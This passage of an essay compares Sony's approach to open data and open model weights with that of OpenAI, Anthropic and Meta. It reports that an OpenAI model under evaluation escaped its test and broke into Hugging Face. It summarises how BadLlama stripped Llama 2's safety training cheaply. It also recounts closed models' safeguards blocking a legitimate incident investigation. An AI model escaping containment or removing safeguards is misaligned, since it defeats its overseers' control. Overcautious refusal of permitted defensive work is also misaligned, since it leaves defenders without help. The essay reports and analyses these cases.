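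FHIBE isn't open by the usual standards of open data, which allow anyone to reuse and share material for any purpose. But the restrictions have a good justification, because they help protect subjects' right to withdraw, which they can do at any time while keeping their payment. When someone withdraws, Sony AI replaces their images where it can, issues a new version and tells every user to delete the old one. It can contact every user only because it knows who has downloaded the dataset, which it wouldn't if users were free to pass on copies.

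Even so, the right depends on users following instructions. Sony AI does not track what they do with the files, and a withdrawal does not affect research or software already derived from the images. Hutiri and Hoag also concede that Sony can't guarantee anonymity. The consent forms warned subjects of this, and vendors had to tell them that strangers might use their pictures for deepfakes.

FHIBE is a reasonable answer to the question Spranger discussed at SXSW, because people can choose to be seen for a limited purpose and can change their minds. It is also the clearest case of Sony sharing data since Kitano spoke of working with the open-source community on models and data. But Sony AI started the project before the AI Alliance existed, and everyone who wrote the article was from Sony AI.

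### Music and the limits of open data

Sony's music business has been much less willing to share. In May 2024 Sony Music Group wrote to more than 700 AI developers and streaming services and asked whether they had already used its songs. It also published a declaration that forbade anyone to train AI on its recordings, compositions, lyrics or artwork without a licence.

The declaration was an opt-out. European copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved the right, so a large owner has good reason to object publicly. Opting out is much harder for a songwriter who doesn't know which developers have copied a song and can't write to 700 of them. An objection also comes too late for a model already trained on the work. FHIBE was opt-in, so Sony AI could not use anyone's picture until that person had agreed. Sony Music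 likewise requires developers to get a licence before using its catalogue, but it had to use the opt-out system to assert that rule.

Sony AI's researchers have published methods that could help owners enforce their rights. One estimates how much a song influenced a piece of generated music by making the trained model "unlearn" the song and measuring how the model changes. Another recognises shared musical material in short excerpts. The researchers also tested watermarks, the inaudible marks that identify a recording, and found that existing ones often do not survive compression by AI.

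This research has commercial uses. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)*, citing Nikkei Asia, said in February 2026 that it could help songwriters claim compensation. Sony can connect directly to an AI developer's model if the developer cooperates; otherwise it has to work from the generated music.

Publishing these methods is consistent with withholding the songs. Spranger promised in 2021 to share research results, and a researcher can explain how to trace a song's influence without giving anyone the right to copy it. Much of the catalogue is also the work of artists who have their own interest in how developers use it. Sony's position does restrict the release of training data. If Sony trained a model on its catalogue and published the weights, other researchers could study the model but could not repeat the training.

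Openness about data can also mean disclosing what a model was trained on. As a music company, Sony gains when other developers do this, because it can't charge for uses it doesn't know about, even as it refuses them permission to copy its music.

The strongest objection to Sony's position is that small research groups can't afford to comply with it. Gifford thought scraping was wrong, but regretted that the groups that can't pay for data are the ones that most need to scrape it. A strict rule of consent and payment would favour companies that are rich or already own large collections, and Sony fits both descriptions. The rule could increase the concentration that *Stretching Each Dollar* was meant to reduce. This doesn't justify taking work without permission, but cheap computing won't open up the field if only large companies can get the data.

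### Noetra's promise of release

Sony will face these questions on a much larger scale at Noetra, the Japanese foundation-model company it backs. Noetra plans to build its models in stages from the fiscal year ending in March 2027, starting with a reasoning model that has a good command of Japanese. By fiscal 2028 it wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio together, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands space and other physical properties well enough for use in the real world.

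The timing of Noetra's promised releases will depend on research progress and practical use. Noetra announced no licence or price at its launch and did not commit to releasing weights, so it could keep the promise by offering access to a service.

The backers' stated aims give Noetra reasons both for and against releasing its weights openly. Junichi Miyakawa, SoftBank's chief executive, wants Japanese companies to be able to use their industrial data securely within the country, and NEC's Takayuki Morita spoke of economic security and of turning Japan's know-how and physical data into value. Both aims are a reason to be careful with weights that foreign competitors could download. But Morita also wanted to expand the choice of Japanese models, and open weights would let many more companies adapt them.

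Several other participants, including Sakana AI, Tokyo Electron and Mitsubishi Electric, also have ties to the AI Alliance, but those ties don't commit them to open weights. Sony needs a public release less than most because its engineers are helping to build the models, so it can learn from the work whether or not anyone else gets the weights.

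## Sony's position beside that of closed laboratories

Noetra has yet to say whether the public can download its weights, but that is only one of the choices that make an AI company open or closed. Companies also choose how much research to publish, what to reveal about their training data and which safety tools to share. OpenAI and Anthropic have a reputation as closed laboratories because they keep their best weights private. They are harder to tell apart from Sony AI and Meta on the other choices.

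### Four separate choices

All four companies publish research, but they differ in what they leave out. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) explained how to train a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, a method that any competitor could copy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Sony AI disclosed far more about its image generator, which cost $1,890 to train, but it also had much less to lose by doing so.

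Closed laboratories sometimes disclose their failures too. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). OpenAI was still evaluating the model, so the public learned of a risk during development, as Spranger had wanted in 2021. But Hugging Face had already reported the break-in, so OpenAI may have had little choice but to disclose its part in it.

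The companies differ more over releasing model weights, but they do not divide simply into open and closed. OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and continued to sell access to stronger models. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Sony AI has released small research models.

Meta was once the best-known American champion of open weights, but its policy now resembles OpenAI's. It kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private at the launch in April 2026, which Ars Technica, in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), called "a clean break" from the open Llama models. In August it promised to release the weights of version 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). On 15 October it published them under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms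 is the same model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two desktop computers. Many developers can use it for free, but the licence limits commercial use, so the model is not open-source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Meta has not released a stronger model, Muse Wonder. It had published no performance data for Wonder by late October, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with a recent suggestion by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

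Even open-weight developers disclose less about their training data than about other aspects of their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the data that the open-source definition requires. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open described the model's size, safety checks and licence, but not its training data. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists broad kinds of source, such as public web pages, material from third parties and data from users who had opted in, but not individual works. Sony AI has been far more specific. Its researchers named the collections used to train their image generator and documented the consent-based dataset FHIBE almost picture by picture. The comparison is unfairly favourable to Sony, however, because the image generator is a low-cost research model and FHIBE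 is a test set. A fair comparison would require a large commercial model from Sony, which has not announced one.

Safety tools are the easiest to share. Sony took part in the AI Alliance's safety group, which people from Meta and IBM led. OpenAI and Anthropic were founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI, which the industry set up in July 2024 to make AI applications more secure. The coalition works under OASIS, a nonprofit that oversees open-source software projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). So joining a shared safety project doesn't distinguish Sony from the closed laboratories.

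### The case for keeping weights private

A developer that sells access to a model can later add a filter, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights loses these options once people have downloaded them. If it then finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch.

Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests by adjusting the weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Closed developers often add separate software that screens questions and answers, but someone running a model on their own computer can leave it out.

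These problems matter more as models become better at dangerous tasks. Without its safeguards, a model that writes mediocre phishing emails does limited harm, but one that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, or help someone make a pathogen, could do a great deal. Publishing that model's weights gives its abilities to everyone with enough hardware to run it.

A developer that keeps control of its model can offer it with different safeguards to different users. Anthropic did this on 9 November 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model at the same price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research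 can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Anthropic could not maintain that distinction if it published the weights, because anyone able to remove Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos without applying for it.

### How much time withholding buys

How much protection this gives depends partly on how soon another developer releases an equally capable model. Hugging Face (2026) published *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Fall 2026* on 30 November. According to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the report found that leading open models matched the scores of closed ones two to five months later.

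The gap varies a lot by task. On a software engineering test, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. GLM-5.3 also cost $3.99 per task, less than a third of Fable 5's $13.41. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models tested scored below 10%. A laboratory that worries about scientific misuse may therefore have a longer lead than the average suggests.

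The latest measurement is from 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open model's score on a combined index. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

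The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. Raschka found a lag at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3, so open models have stayed a few months behind without clearly catching up. The comparison covers only publicly available closed models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case open models are further behind the best existing models.

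A three-month delay is useful if people use it to build protections. Programmers can find and patch many software vulnerabilities in that time, especially with the help of the restricted model. The delay is much less useful against biological misuse, for which there is no fix that can be distributed quickly. In that case, withholding weights only postpones the problem unless every capable developer does it.

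### The letter and the alliance of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 the United States government was debating whether to restrict open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter against such restrictions on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's copy of the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on safety grounds.

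The signatories conceded the main argument for closed development, that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They replied that closed models can also be breached, misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They argued that open models let many more people look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that if society depends on a few closed models, each provider becomes a single point of failure and holds a great deal of power.

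At the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one, according to 凤凰网's account of the Hugging Face report. This is good evidence that open weights help research, but it doesn't show that outsiders find dangerous flaws before criminals do, or that users install the corrected versions. A closed laboratory can also invite outsiders to test its models, but it chooses the testers and what they may examine.

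The argument about power is stronger for using models than for making them. A hospital or small company that holds a copy of the weights doesn't depend on a supplier's prices or goodwill. But it usually can't train the next model itself, and will get one only if a rich developer releases it. Zuckerberg argued in August, according to Fortune, that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, yet Meta alone decides who can use Muse Wonder.

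On 27 July NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops and shares open tools for cybersecurity. Its main example was the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

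This shows how safeguards can hinder legitimate users, and it is more awkward for closed laboratories because the attacker was one of their own models. But attackers can download GLM 5.2 as well, so one successful defence doesn't establish whether open models help defenders or attackers more overall. Anthropic's verification programmes partly address the problem by giving approved defenders a model with fewer restrictions, but they are of little help to an organisation that discovers a break-in before it has applied.

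The letter's supporters also included companies that sell mostly closed models. Google and OpenAI signed it over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already backed it publicly, as HotHardware noted. Anthropic did not sign. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the new alliance's partners, and NVIDIA itself held that the world needs both closed and open models.

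Sony was not among the letter's first 25 signatories or the more than 270 that Microsoft listed on 3 August. It is also missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance's list of partners, which has grown to more than 100 names. The letter's focus on American leadership doesn't fully explain Sony's absence, because foreign companies signed it, including Sakana AI, which is, like Sony, a Japanese founding member of the AI Alliance. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT and Samsung Electronics joined the security alliance.

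Sony, which helped found a coalition for open AI in 2023, did not publicly join either of these two campaigns for open models in 2026. Its absence does not show that it opposed them. Meta is also missing from the security alliance, yet less than three months later it released what was then the most capable American open-weight model. Sony may have disagreed, seen no benefit in signing or never received an invitation.

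### Safeguards built in before release

Developers of open models can also try to make them safer before release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against the company's own thresholds for the most severe risks. Meta reported strong safeguards, but did not say in the announcement whether users could remove them through further training, the weakness that *BadLlama* exposed.

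A developer can also try to limit what a model learns by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This should be harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model the missing material rather than just get it to use what it has already learned.

But filtering alone is unlikely to stop hackers from misusing open weights. Much of hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Filtering may work better for a narrower subject, such as how to make a particular pathogen.

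### How far Spranger's reasoning reaches

Spranger's 2021 argument about detecting problems supports the case for outside scrutiny. People can test a model much more thoroughly with its weights than with only a paper about it. Outsiders who have the weights can find defects like the ones he cites, bias in hiring tools and pedestrian detectors, and the developer can then correct them.

Spranger's argument for openness does not answer the case for closed development. He assumed that exposing a risk helps to reduce it, but this fails when the exposure itself gives people a dangerous ability that nobody can take back. Sony AI has a milder version of this problem with FHIBE, because it has to rely on users to delete withdrawn pictures. An open-weight developer usually can't even contact everyone who has a copy, since users can pass the weights on.

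The argument about legitimacy applies to every company here because it requires them to share information, not weights. If society must know what research is going on and why, Anthropic owes the public an account of what its models can do and how it decides who gets Mythos, and Meta owes a similar account for Muse Wonder. A developer could provide this without releasing any weights. Releasing all of them would not be enough if the developer didn't explain the model's data or risks.

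Spranger did not discuss concentrated power in the essay. He came closer in *Stretching Each Dollar*, the later paper on cheap image generators, but its remedy was to make training cheaper, not to oblige the largest developers to give their models away.

### What the companies sell

Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens, or pieces of words, that a customer sends to Fable 5.2, and $40 per million that the model produces. If it released the weights without restrictions, cloud companies could run the model themselves and keep the fee. OpenAI also sells access to its best models. Both companies have safety and commercial reasons to withhold weights, so outsiders can't tell from that decision how much each reason matters.

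Sony earns its money from games, music, films, electronics and image sensors, so it can publish a method for training image generators without giving away anything its customers pay for. Its catalogue of music and film is the part of its business most like a closed laboratory's weights, because others can use both only on the owner's terms.

This puts Sony at odds with some supporters of open models. In his August essay, Zuckerberg complained that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and asked Washington to reduce them so that American open models could lead. The passages quoted in International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) do not mention copyright. But Meta wants easier access to data, while Sony, as a music company, insists on licences, so their interests differ even though both were founding members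 of the AI Alliance.
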